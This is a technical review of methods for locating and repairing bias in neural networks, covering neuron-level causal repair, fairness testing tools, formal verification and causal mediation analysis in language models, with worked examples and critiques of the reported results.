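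Their rule can also identify a neuron as responsible for bias in a network whose groups have equal acceptance rates. Suppose the lender accepts scores above 1.5, and qualification is either 0 or 2, equally often in both groups. Everyone with a qualification of 2 gets the loan and nobody else does, so the gap in acceptance rates is zero. When the qualification neuron, h1, is fixed at 1 or 1.5, the lender accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0. When it is fixed at 0, 0.5 or 2, the lender treats the groups alike. The average gap across these five values is 40 percentage points, so the rule counts the neuron as responsible for bias, even though differences in qualification were preventing group from affecting anyone's decision.

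The scores work better for neurons that act as switches. Suppose group affects the network's output only when a third neuron, h3, is on, and h3 is normally on for a tenth of applicants. Holding h3 on makes group affect the output for every applicant, so h3 correctly gets a high score. The 33 census neurons that Zhang and Sun counted as responsible could therefore include switches like h3, neurons like h1 whose normal variation keeps the gap down, or both. A neuron that only passes information about sex towards the decision would fall below the threshold.

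CARE can reduce bias even if it selects the wrong neurons, because it changes their weights and does not just hold their activations constant. If h1 also receives the applicant's group as an input with a weight of zero, the search can change that weight to −1. Then h1 equals qualification minus group, the two effects of group cancel, and N equals qualification alone. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the method found the source of the bias. A comparison with other neurons would give better evidence.

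### CARE against random neurons

Sun and colleagues compared CARE's neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen ones, using the same search. Across the six fairness cases, the random neurons reduced unfairness by 73.7% on average, compared with 61.9% for CARE's, but they lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, compared with 1.5 for CARE's. Choosing neurons by gradient reduced unfairness by 73.6% and lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. Searching over all the weights for the same length of time reduced unfairness by 67.8% and lowered accuracy by 20.1 points.

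Some of the extra fairness probably came from breaking the network. A network that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, and on unbalanced data it can still look accurate. Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NEUFAIR* that on the Bank Marketing data, where the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit, answering "no" for everyone is right 88% of the time. About 76% of the people in the census data earn less than $50,000, so predicting that for everyone would be right about as often. When the search could change every weight, it removed all of the racial gap from the census network and all of the age gap from the bank network, but their accuracy fell to 75% and 86%, no better than giving everyone the same answer.

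CARE's selection avoided most of this damage, but the comparison doesn't show that its neurons are better places to remove bias, because the two repairs ended at different points on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Sun and colleagues used the same α for both. If they had raised α for the random-neuron repair until it also lost about 1.5 points of accuracy, the remaining difference in fairness would have measured the value of the causal score.

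### Other ways to choose neurons

DICE, by Monjezi and colleagues, measures bias in bits. It runs one applicant through the network with every combination of protected attributes and counts the distinguishable scores. If there are k, the network has used log2 k bits of protected information. For example, if 16 combinations of sex, race and age produce four different scores, the network has used two of a possible four bits. An ordinary test for discriminatory instances would treat this applicant the same as one with 16 different scores, but DICE ranks the one with 16 as more severe.

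To locate the bias, DICE finds the layer where changing the protected attributes causes the largest jump in activations compared with earlier layers. This was the second layer in seven of the ten networks that Monjezi and colleagues tested. DICE then switches each neuron in that layer on and off and measures how much the bias changes. It repairs the network by holding a single neuron permanently on or off. In the census network, turning off neuron 15 reduced the average number of distinguishable scores from 22.7 to 18.2 and lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85%. Across the ten networks, the better of the two single-neuron repairs reduced this average by between 5% and 64%, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points.

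A change to one neuron is easy to inspect, and Monjezi and colleagues say that the layered structure of networks makes this kind of causal repair possible. But DICE's score also fails in the two-neuron example. Turning h2 on raises everyone's score by the same amount, and turning it off raises nobody's. The bias is zero in both cases, so the difference is zero and DICE would miss the neuron that carries information about group membership. Monjezi and colleagues also did not test whether a random neuron from the same layer would have worked as well.

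NEUFAIR doesn't score neurons individually. Dasu and colleagues look directly for a set of neurons to disable, judging each set by how biased the network is without it. A network with 124 hidden neurons has about 2 × 10^37 such sets, too many to try them all, so they use simulated annealing. The search adds or removes one neuron at a time and always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts a change that raises the cost by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search proceeds, so it can escape poor solutions early on. The cost is

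EOD + p × EOD0 × [1 if F1 < t × F1,0, otherwise 0]

EOD is the larger of the two gaps in equalised odds, and EOD0 is its value in the original network. F1 measures performance and falls to zero if the network never predicts the favourable outcome, and F1,0 is its original value. The user sets the penalty p and the tolerance t. Because the cost depends on F1, a network that rejects everyone can't get a good result.

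This search would find h2 in the two-neuron example, since disabling it removes the gap. Dasu and colleagues report that the method reduced bias by up to 69% in tests on seven networks, and that it failed in one case. Disabling the set of neurons it finds makes the network fairer, but this may be because several effects offset one another. The search doesn't identify which neuron in the set carried the protected attribute.

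FairNeuron is further from causal analysis than its description suggests. *FAIRNEURON* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that training for accuracy and training for fairness can push the same neuron in opposite directions, but its algorithm never computes these directions. For each training example, the algorithm traces the path of neurons that contributed most to the output. It flags paths that few examples use, on the theory that biased reasoning must be rare in an accurate network. It then retrains the network, using dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training) only on the examples that follow flagged paths. The algorithm doesn't use the protected attribute to choose paths, so it could equally flag examples that are unusual for reasons unrelated to bias, such as people with rare jobs.

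The results are mixed. On the census data, the statistical parity difference fell from 7.9 points to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.2%. On German Credit, the difference barely moved, from 4.8 points to 4.7. On COMPAS, it fell from 34.1 points to 1.3, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 79.9%. A rise that large suggests the original COMPAS network was poorly trained. Gao and colleagues also report identical figures for this original network and one trained with dropout on every example, so it is unclear what they were comparing against.

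As a useful control, they also applied dropout to a random group of examples of the same size. The network was then 74.9% accurate and the difference was 32.5 points. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter, even if the explanation for it is wrong.

### Choosing a generic method from the spread of causal effects

Zhang and Sun use causal scores to choose a repair and leave the repair itself to a generic method. This was their response to finding that generic methods often made bias worse. They score every input attribute and hidden neuron as described above, and calculate the percentage of each that counts as responsible. Then they follow three rules:

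1. If at most 10% of the attributes and at most 10% of the neurons are responsible, adjust the network's decisions after training.
2. Otherwise, if responsibility is more uneven among the attributes than among the neurons, change the training data.
3. Otherwise, change the training objective.

The method measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores of the responsible attributes or neurons divided by their mean. It assumes that the data is the likely source of the problem if a few attributes stand out, and that training is the likely source if a few neurons do. For sex in the census network, three attributes and 33 neurons were responsible. The coefficient was higher for the neurons (0.152) than for the attributes (0.041), so the recommended repair is to change the training objective.

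Some of the decisions were much closer. For sex and race together in COMPAS, the two coefficients were 0.0018 and 0.002. The rules again recommend changing the objective, but such a small difference could easily be noise. None of the ten cases triggered the first rule, so the experiments don't test it.

The rules picked the best category of method in seven of ten cases when methods were judged by how much they reduced the group gap, and in all ten when Zhang and Sun subtracted any loss of accuracy from the improvement in fairness. The three extra successes were all on COMPAS, where reject-option classification reduced the gap most but appeared to lower accuracy by more than 30%. That loss looks like the result of a fault in the set-up, as discussed in the previous section, and a later study did not find it. Without it, the rules might have been right in only seven cases on the second measure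 too.

Zhang and Sun also tested the rules on the same networks they used to design them. The ten cases involve only four networks, and cases from the same network usually received the same recommendation, so a rule that assigned each dataset its best category would do almost as well. The rules also recommend only a category. Within in-processing and post-processing, Zhang and Sun pick the method with the best improvement and the smallest loss of accuracy, which requires trying them. The census recommendation remained the best choice on ten new random splits of the data and on slightly altered records, but testing the rules on new datasets would be more informative.

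### SHARPEN and a better control

Other tools for repairing unfair neurons include RUNNER (2024) and FairFLRep (2025). In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that these tools and NEUFAIR may be limited to particular problems or types of network. They designed SHARPEN to handle bias, adversarial attacks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network, such as classifying any image with a small white square as an aeroplane.

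SHARPEN ranks neurons by their Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join a team. Computing this exactly for the neurons of a network would take far too long, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that compares activations with those from a pool of reference inputs and needs only one backward pass. It runs the same input through a faulty network and a clean one, and scores each neuron by how much its contribution differs:

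score(h) = |S_faulty(h) − S_clean(h)|

It averages these scores to find the most suspicious layers, and then selects the highest-scoring neurons within them.

The clean network for a backdoor is the one that existed before the attack, but Sun, Chen and colleagues do not define one for bias. A biased network usually has no earlier, unbiased version, and anyone who had one could use it instead of repairing the biased one. They may have trained a second network for comparison or contrasted two sets of inputs, but these two methods would measure different things. The fairness results are therefore hard to reproduce or interpret from the published description.

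SHARPEN repairs the selected neurons with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm draws random sets of weight changes, keeps the better ones, and adjusts the distribution from which it draws the next sets. It also learns which weights should change together; particle swarm optimisation does this poorly. The objective penalises remaining bias, any loss of accuracy, activations that differ from those on ordinary inputs, and large changes to the weights.

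Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN on two networks, one trained on census data and one on German Credit data, using five combinations of network and protected attribute. On average, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78.1% and accuracy by 1.8%. The best competing method, IDNN, which freezes the outputs of selected neurons, reduced unfairness by 68.4% and accuracy by 4.0%. IDNN reduced unfairness more than SHARPEN for one combination, sex in the census data (72.2% against 57.1%), but lost more accuracy.

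These percentages would be smaller if the researchers had measured the gap in acceptance rates. They define unfairness as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' predictions, which grows roughly with the square of the gap. If a lender's acceptance rates for two groups move from 40% and 20% to 35% and 25%, the gap halves, but the divergence falls by 76%, from 0.105 to 0.025. A 78% fall in unfairness may therefore mean that the gap roughly halved.

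The most valuable part of the study is its control. For race in the census data, Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired equal numbers of top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons. CARE's results for the same attribute and data are a useful comparison.

| Method | Neurons changed | Reduction in unfairness | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | Top-ranked | 90.8% | 2.37% |
| SHARPEN | Random | 36.4% | 1.54% |
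| SHARPEN | Bottom-ranked | 16.7% | 3.05% |
| CARE | Top 10% by causal score | 72.2% | 3.2 points |
| CARE | Random | 99.5% | 14.2 points |

SHARPEN's three repairs reduced accuracy by similar amounts, so the comparison between them is much fairer than CARE's. The penalty on large weight changes may have stopped the search from breaking the network when it was changing random neurons. Changing the top-ranked neurons reduced unfairness two and a half times as much as changing random ones, which is good evidence that changing particular neurons can reduce bias more than changing the same number of others. Converted to approximate gaps in acceptance rates, the reductions would be about 70%, 20% and 9%, and the repairs would rank in the same order.

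Sun, Chen and colleagues also ran this control on only one of the five combinations they tested for fairness, and they give a single figure for the random neurons, with no range across different random choices. They set aside separate test inputs for backdoors and adversarial attacks but describe no such split for fairness. The German Credit network's starting accuracy of 98% again suggests memorised data. The result also does not support the causal scores in CARE or in Zhang and Sun's work, because SHARPEN ranks neurons differently.

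The controls for the other two tasks suggest that bias is more spread out than other faults. When SHARPEN repaired random neurons in an image network with a backdoor, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.5%, compared with 99.1% when it repaired the top-ranked neurons. For adversarial attacks, the figures were 0.5% and 95%. Repairing random neurons was far more effective against bias. One likely reason is that information about race reaches the decision by many routes, so the search can compensate for it in many places, as in the two-neuron example.

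Sun, Chen and colleagues also replaced CMA-ES with a different search algorithm, RACOS, and kept the same neurons. Unfairness fell by 87.4% on average and accuracy by 3.0%, so the repair doesn't depend on CMA-ES to succeed.

### Running times on larger networks

These methods take minutes on small networks. CARE took two to seven minutes per fairness repair on a dual-core computer, and DICE took nine to 26 minutes. Zhang and Sun's analysis took less than ten minutes.

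The CARE and SHARPEN studies tested fairness repair only on small networks for tabular data, so their times for larger networks come from removing backdoors. Sun and colleagues ran CARE on image networks with 31,610 to 107,595 neurons in about eight to nine minutes, but they applied it only to the dense layers near the output. When Sun, Chen and colleagues ran CARE on VGG16, an image network, it took about 11 hours, including nine and a half to locate neurons, and reduced the backdoor's success rate by less than 2%. SHARPEN took three minutes, including 12 seconds to locate neurons, and reduced the success rate by 87% to nearly 100%, depending on the type of attack.

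CARE is slow because it runs the network separately for every neuron it tests. In the census example this took nearly a second per neuron. At that rate, a million neurons would take more than a week, and each run also takes much longer in a large network. Deep SHAP avoids the separate runs, but Sun, Chen and colleagues still name the computation needed to estimate Shapley values as an obstacle to using SHARPEN on large language models. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) lists scalability, the computation required and making repairs generalise among the main challenges for causal repair.

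## Searching for discriminatory inputs and proving their absence

A discriminatory instance is easy to recognise by comparing the decisions for two people who differ only in the protected attribute, but finding one can take many attempts. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a census network in which only 3.1% of randomly generated people were discriminatory instances by sex. The search is easier when the network is differentiable, because the gradient shows which changes to a person's attributes would move the score towards the cutoff, where changing the person's sex is most likely to reverse the decision.

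### Search without gradients

The simplest black-box tool is Themis, from Galhotra and colleagues. It draws a random value for each attribute, then changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. On the census network it would have to try about 32 people to find one discriminatory instance. But random search also estimates how common these instances are. With 10,000 random people, the estimate of 3.1% would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A search that concentrates on areas likely to contain discriminatory instances can't provide this estimate, because it finds them more often than they occur overall.

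Aequitas, another black-box tool, also starts with random inputs, but then looks for more discriminatory instances near the ones it has found. It learns which attributes led to earlier finds and changes those more often. However, it uses the same probabilities for every person, so it tends to generate the same people again. Symbolic Generation is thorough but slow. It fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs for people similar to a given person, then uses a constraint solver to construct people who would take other paths through the tree.

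### Search with gradients

Zhang and colleagues' white-box tool, ADF, has two phases. The global phase looks for discriminatory instances in many different places:

1. Take a person x from the dataset, and find the person x′ who differs from x only in the protected attribute and whose score differs most from x's.
2. If the network makes different decisions about x and x′, stop, because x is a discriminatory instance.
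3. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the loss at both x and x′. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected attribute, change that attribute by one unit in the direction that raises the loss. This pushes both people towards the cutoff, and one may cross it before the other.
4. Move any value outside its permitted range back inside, and start again with the new person, up to ten times.

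In one example, ADF started from a seed in the census data, a man who worked 40 hours a week and whose native country was missing. It raised his hours to 41, changed three category codes by one, and set his native country to the last one on the list. The network's decision about this new person depended on sex.

The local phase then searches near each discriminatory instance for more. The goal is now to keep the two people on opposite sides of the cutoff, so the search favors attributes with little effect on the score. It picks an attribute with probability proportional to 1/(|g| + |g′|), where g and g′ are the gradients for x and x′, and changes it by one unit in a random direction. In the example, it picked hours per week, which had a 61% chance, and lowered the value from 41 back to 40, which produced another new discriminatory instance.

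EIDIG, a faster successor, keeps the two phases but spends less time computing gradients. It differentiates the network's output instead of the loss, and recalculates the local probabilities only every few steps. It also adds part of the past gradients to each new one, which helps keep the search moving in a useful direction.

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) scores each neuron by how much its activation changes, on average, when only the protected attribute changes. It picks the layer with the largest changes, treats that layer's most responsive neurons as biased, and searches for inputs that make those neurons respond even more. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the score is 1 for h2, which encodes the group, and 0 for h1, so NeuronFair finds the neuron that CARE's ranking could miss. A high score doesn't show that a neuron affects the decision, because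 later layers may not use it.

### How many instances each tool finds

Zheng and colleagues compared the tools on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. These are the averages:

| Tool | What it uses | Discriminatory instances found | Seconds per 1,000 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Inputs and outputs | 13,212 | 574 |
| Symbolic Generation | Inputs and outputs | Not comparable | 2,736 |
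| ADF | Gradients | 103,821 | 303 |
| EIDIG | Gradients | 126,537 | 189 |
| NeuronFair | Gradients and activations | 177,838 | 150 |

The white-box tools found eight to 13 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas but were only two to four times as fast. Much of the difference in the number found arises because Aequitas runs out of new people to generate. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, ADF found nearly 25 times as many instances as Aequitas but was only about twice as fast (80 seconds per 1,000 instances, against 164).

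The totals also include many near-copies, such as a man who works 40 hours and an otherwise identical man who works 41. Counts from the global phase alone are a better measure of how well a tool explores. For sex in the census data, 864 of the 1,000 people that NeuronFair generated in this phase were discriminatory instances, compared with 404 for EIDIG, 261 for ADF and 35 for Aequitas.

Zheng and colleagues found that many more discriminatory instances improved repair only slightly. They retrained each network on a tenth of the instances each tool had found, then measured the share of discriminatory instances among random people. NeuronFair supplied about 13 times as many examples as Aequitas, and retraining on them reduced this share by 87.2% on average, compared with 81.2% for Aequitas.

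### Whether the generated people could exist

ADF checks that each value is permitted, but not that the values make sense together. It also treats category codes as quantities, so adding one to a country code can change a person's country to an unrelated one. In the census example, a missing country became a real one. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a generated case in which a 10-year-old gets a loan. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) criticises white-box tools for often failing to produce natural instances.

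Testing a network on unrealistic people can make it look more or less discriminatory than it is. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of discriminatory instances both in real datasets and among 100,000 people sampled from all possible inputs. For age, the share in COMPAS was 44.9% among real records and 10.9% among sampled people, while in the Bank Marketing data it was 1.1% and 6.7%. A tester who wants to know how many applicants are affected should therefore start with real records.

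Xiao and colleagues' black-box tool, LIMI, tries to generate more plausible test records using a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn random vectors into realistic records. LIMI generates many records, runs them through the tested network, and fits a flat boundary between the random vectors that lead to favourable and unfavourable decisions. It then moves new random vectors to this boundary and tests the records they produce, along with candidates on either side. Compared with six earlier tools, LIMI found 9.4 times as many discriminatory instances on average and worked 8.7 times as fast. The instances were also 19.7% more natural, measured by how closely their distribution matched the original data.

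### Estimating gradients from outside

A black-box tester can also estimate the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, took EIDIG's search and replaced each true gradient with an estimate from the network's scores:

gi ≈ (f(x + h ei) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the score, ei is a vector that changes only attribute i, and h is the size of the change. For a person with 12 attributes, this takes 13 scores, which the network can compute in one or two batches.

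Across 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory instances than EIDIG and was 15.9% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. MAFT found 14.7 times as many instances as Aequitas. Its estimated gradients mostly pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones. Wang and colleagues recommend a step size of h = 1, the distance from one category to the next. At this size, the estimate directly measures the effect of the change the search is about to make, which may be why it works so well.

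For small tabular networks, then, black-box search performs about as well as EIDIG. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare MAFT with NeuronFair. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, NeuronFair found 41% more instances than EIDIG and took 21% less time per instance. MAFT also needs the network's scores. If a lender reveals only "accept" or "reject", most one-unit changes to an input leave the answer the same, so the estimated gradient is usually zero.

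Gradients should have a larger advantage when inputs are large. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so estimating its gradient this way takes 12,289 scores, whereas backpropagation takes one backward pass. However, that pass can be slow. When Zhang and colleagues used ADF on networks that detect toxic comments, it took slightly longer than random word replacement to find 5,000 discriminatory instances, because most of the time was spent computing gradients through a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. ADF found 2.7 times as many discriminatory instances as random replacement, but mainly because it generated more texts. Of the distinct texts, 91.7% were discriminatory instances with ADF and 82.7% with random replacement. The texts also had problems, such as one in which ADF replaced the name of one ethnic group with that of another, which its dictionary listed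 as a synonym.

### Covering a whole region of inputs

No search can show that a network has no discriminatory instances left. Verification methods try to prove their absence by reasoning about every input in a region at once, which requires the network's weights.

The networks in this section mostly use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse exactly. But a network with four hidden neurons has 16 possible on-off patterns, and each extra neuron doubles that number.

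*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) reduces this number by dividing the input space into pieces in which most neurons are always on or always off. Its example is a small credit network with two inputs, age and the amount requested, both scaled from 0 to 1. The paper's tool, LIBRA, splits the range of amounts and leaves age free to vary. It proves that age never changes the decision for amounts below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it finds that age can affect the decision from 0.54 upwards, a region covering 21% of the input space. Above 0.75, too many neurons could be either on or off, so LIBRA leaves that quarter unexamined unless the user allows more computation.

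Interval bound propagation is faster but less precise. It takes the lowest and highest possible values of each input and works out the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron, layer by layer. Ma and colleagues illustrate it with this network:

y = 1 − 0.1(ReLU(x1 + 6x2) + ReLU(x1 − 6x2))

The protected attribute x1 ranges from 0 to 8, and x2 ranges from −1 to 1. Both sums inside the brackets then range from −6 to 14, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 14. The output would be 1 − 0.1 × 28 = −1.8 if both ReLUs were 14, and 1 if both were 0, so the interval bounds are [−1.8, 1].

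The true range is only [−0.6, 1]. The first ReLU reaches 14 only when x2 = 1, and the second only when x2 = −1, so they can't both be 14 for the same person. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for their shared dependence on x2. When both sums are positive, the x2 terms cancel and the total is 2x1, which is at most 16, and when only one is positive, the total is at most 14.

The network accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. It is biased in this region because it accepts a person with x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, who scores 0.2, but rejects a similar person with x1 = 8 and x2 = 1, who scores −0.6. If the constant in the formula were 2 instead of 1, the true range would be [0.4, 2] and the network would accept everyone in the region. However, the interval bounds would be [−0.8, 2], which include negative scores and so would not prove that everyone is accepted. Interval bounds can therefore fail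 to certify a fair region, although they never certify a biased one as fair.

### How ProF repairs a network

Ma and colleagues' method, ProF, uses such bounds to repair a network. It starts with 100 people from the training data, called the repair inputs. For each of them, it considers all similar people, normally those who differ from that person only in the protected attribute.

ProF's first step changes all the layers except the last. It computes interval bounds on the activations of the last hidden layer for each group of similar people. It then uses gradient descent to narrow these bounds while keeping the ordinary loss low on a small set of training records (100 for German Credit and 500 for the other datasets). After 200 steps of gradient descent, similar people should have similar activations. The network must be differentiable because ProF follows the gradient of the bounds with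 respect to the weights.

Narrower bounds don't guarantee equal decisions, so the second step changes the last layer. ProF looks for the smallest change to that layer's weights and constant such that, for each repair input, the network accepts either all similar people or none of them. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each repair input has one such variable, which is 1 if the network accepts the whole group and 0 if the network rejects it.

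The constraints are not linear at first, because they multiply unknown weights by unknown activations. ProF solves this with duality. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score in a region is a linear program, and its answer equals that of a second, "dual" problem:

min {c·p : Ap ≤ d} = max {−λ·d : Aᵀλ = −c, λ ≥ 0}

Here p contains the activations and inputs, c contains the last layer's weights, and A and d describe the region. On the right-hand side, c no longer multiplies an unknown, so a standard solver can choose the weights and λ together. Any λ that satisfies the constraints gives a lower bound on the score.

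ProF also describes the region more precisely in this step by using linear bounds, which limit the activations in terms of the inputs. In the example, the first ReLU is at most 0.7(x1 + 6x2) + 4.2 and the second is at most 0.7(x1 − 6x2) + 4.2. Adding these bounds cancels the x2 terms, so the total is at most 19.6 instead of 28. To keep every score at zero or above, plain interval bounds would require shrinking both weights from −0.1 to −0.036, while the linear bounds require shrinking them only to −0.051. The true range would allow −0.0625, so the linear bounds still require a larger change than necessary.

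### What the proof covers

The theorem guarantees that the repaired network makes the same decision for everyone similar to each of the 100 repair inputs. It doesn't cover other people, even those in the same dataset. In the networks that Ma and colleagues repaired, an average of only nine of the 100 repair inputs had inconsistent decisions before repair, and in the Bank Marketing network only one did.

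The theorem also doesn't guarantee group fairness. The savings-only network from the lending example would satisfy it without any repair, despite its 25-point gap. It doesn't guarantee correct decisions either. A network that accepts everyone satisfies the theorem, so the guarantee is valuable only if the network stays accurate.

### ProF against simpler repairs

Ma and colleagues compared ProF with CARE, flip fine-tuning and GRFT. CARE repairs the neurons with the highest causal scores, while flip fine-tuning and GRFT don't identify responsible neurons. GRFT trains the network to give similar outputs to the two people in each discriminatory pair. The table shows averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

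| Method | Fall in discriminatory instances, whole dataset | Fall, sampled inputs | Accuracy loss (points) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProF | 95.9% | 93.2% | 2.27 | 18 seconds |
| GRFT | 71.4% | 72.7% | 3.32 | About 1 second |
| Flip fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.3% | 1.81 | About 1 second |
| CARE | 57.0% | 27.2% | 2.37 | 244 seconds |

ProF removed every inconsistency on the 100 repair inputs, as the theorem guarantees. GRFT reduced the average number of inputs with inconsistent decisions from 9.2 to 2.8, CARE to 3.3 and flip fine-tuning to 3.6.

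ProF also reduced discrimination the most in harder settings. With two protected attributes at once, ProF cut discriminatory instances in the whole dataset by 93.0%, flip fine-tuning by 66.7% and GRFT by 64.0%. CARE's software doesn't support this setting. Ma and colleagues then widened the definition of similar people to allow a small difference in one other attribute, such as an hour of work a week. Under this definition, ProF cut discriminatory instances by 92.2%, GRFT by 69.5% and flip fine-tuning, which never trains on such pairs, by only 32.2%. Across these harder settings, accuracy fell by an average of 2.90 points with ProF, 5.03 with GRFT and 2.12 with flip fine-tuning.

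As a tougher test, Ma and colleagues searched the repaired networks with ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT's own search tool. After ProF's repair, these tools found on average 5% to 16% as many discriminatory instances as before, compared with 37% to 89% after the other repairs. But ProF did much worse for race in the census data, where GRFT's search still found 74% as many instances as in the original network, even though the proof held for all 100 repair inputs.

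ProF's results on German Credit may come from networks that give everyone the same answer. Tests of its repaired networks found no discriminatory instances in the real records, among the 100,000 sampled people or with any of the four search tools. Accuracy was 69.67% both after repair for sex and after repair for age. About 70% of people in this dataset have good credit, so predicting good credit for everyone would produce this pattern. This can't explain the results elsewhere. On the census data, ProF's networks were 82% to 84% accurate, compared with about 76% for predicting a low income for everyone. Leaving out German Credit also changes the averages little, and the average fall in discrimination on sampled inputs would be 89% for ProF and 72% for GRFT.

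### Bounds helped, but localisation did not

ProF's advantage over GRFT probably comes from its bounds, because the advantage is largest where bounds should matter most. When everything except sex is fixed, a group of similar people contains only a man and a woman, so one comparison covers the group. On real records, the two methods gave similar results for sex. Both removed all discriminatory instances from COMPAS, and in the census data ProF left 0.8% and GRFT left 1.0%. Age has many possible values, so a method that compares selected pairs can miss some of them. For age in COMPAS, ProF left 0.5% and GRFT left 19.9%. GRFT did better for race in the census data, leaving 0.6% compared with 1.5% for ProF.

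Some of the difference could come from tuning. Ma and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for ProF in every case instead of adjusting them to each dataset, but they chose those settings for their own method. ProF also trained for longer than GRFT, which finished in about a second. A cleaner test would run ProF's first step with pairs of people in place of bounds and change nothing else.

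CARE's results are less encouraging for white-box repair. It took 244 seconds to find and change the responsible neurons. On average, it reduced discriminatory instances less than flip fine-tuning, which took one second and lost less accuracy. On sampled inputs, the average reduction was 27.2% for CARE and 60.3% for flip fine-tuning, which did better in six of the nine cases.

On real records, flip fine-tuning ranks above CARE only because of one case, age in COMPAS. The averages give more weight to networks that were more biased at the start, and this case accounts for about half of the total. Flip fine-tuning reduced its share of discriminatory instances from 44.9% to 4.8%, while CARE reduced it only to 17.0%. CARE was better in five of the other eight cases. Without age in COMPAS, the average reductions would be about 93% for ProF, 84% for GRFT, 48% for CARE and 29% for flip fine-tuning.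 CARE would then rank above flip fine-tuning but still far below GRFT, which, like flip fine-tuning, doesn't localise bias.

One defence of localisation is that CARE changes at most a tenth of the neurons, while the other methods can change nearly all the weights. CARE also lets the user trade accuracy for fairness, so a different setting might have given better results, but CARE had already lost more accuracy than flip fine-tuning, and it lost 8.4 points on age in COMPAS. A stronger defence is that CARE is only one way of choosing neurons. Ma and colleagues didn't test SHARPEN, whose top-ranked neurons did much better than random ones in its own control.

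The networks were also small and came from earlier studies of fairness verification. Localisation might be more useful in a large model, where changing every weight takes a lot of computation and risks damaging unrelated abilities. However, solving ProF's program can take exponentially long in the worst case, even though the number of whole-number variables depends on the number of repair inputs and not on the size of the network. Interval bounds also tend to get looser with each layer, because every layer can add the kind of error in the two-ReLU example. Ma and colleagues argue that ProF can scale to more complex models, but they tested it only on these four tabular datasets.

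## Locating and disabling the parts of a language model that produce bias

Language models have too many neurons for researchers to test one at a time. CARE, the causal repair method for small networks, would take about five days to test the roughly 459,000 neurons of Llama-3 8B, even if each run were as fast as on a small network. Researchers therefore use gradients, or compare the model's activations on two similar prompts, to choose which parts to disable.

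### Attention heads, MLP neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this vector twice. First, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. Then the layer's neurons, which make up its multilayer perceptron (MLP), process each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps as

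x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Setting the activation to zero is a form of ablation (disabling part of a network) that removes only that neuron's contribution to the sum. Later layers respond to the changed sum, so the final effect can be larger or smaller than the contribution itself.

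### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), an early causal study of bias inside language models, applied a method from medical statistics to GPT-2. A drug can affect a patient's health directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches that the patient treats with aspirin, which makes the aspirin a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's next word.

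In one example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and bias is measured as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The word "nurse" is then replaced with "man".

| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

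Two more runs separate the part of this effect that passes through a particular neuron. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" but holds the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. If the ratio were then 13.0, the direct effect would be about 91.9. Averaging the indirect effect over many sentences gives an average causal effect, like those computed for small networks.

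Vig and colleagues found that a small share of the neurons and attention heads accounted for much of the effect, and that some of them amplified each other. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is nonlinear. Larger models had larger gender effects.

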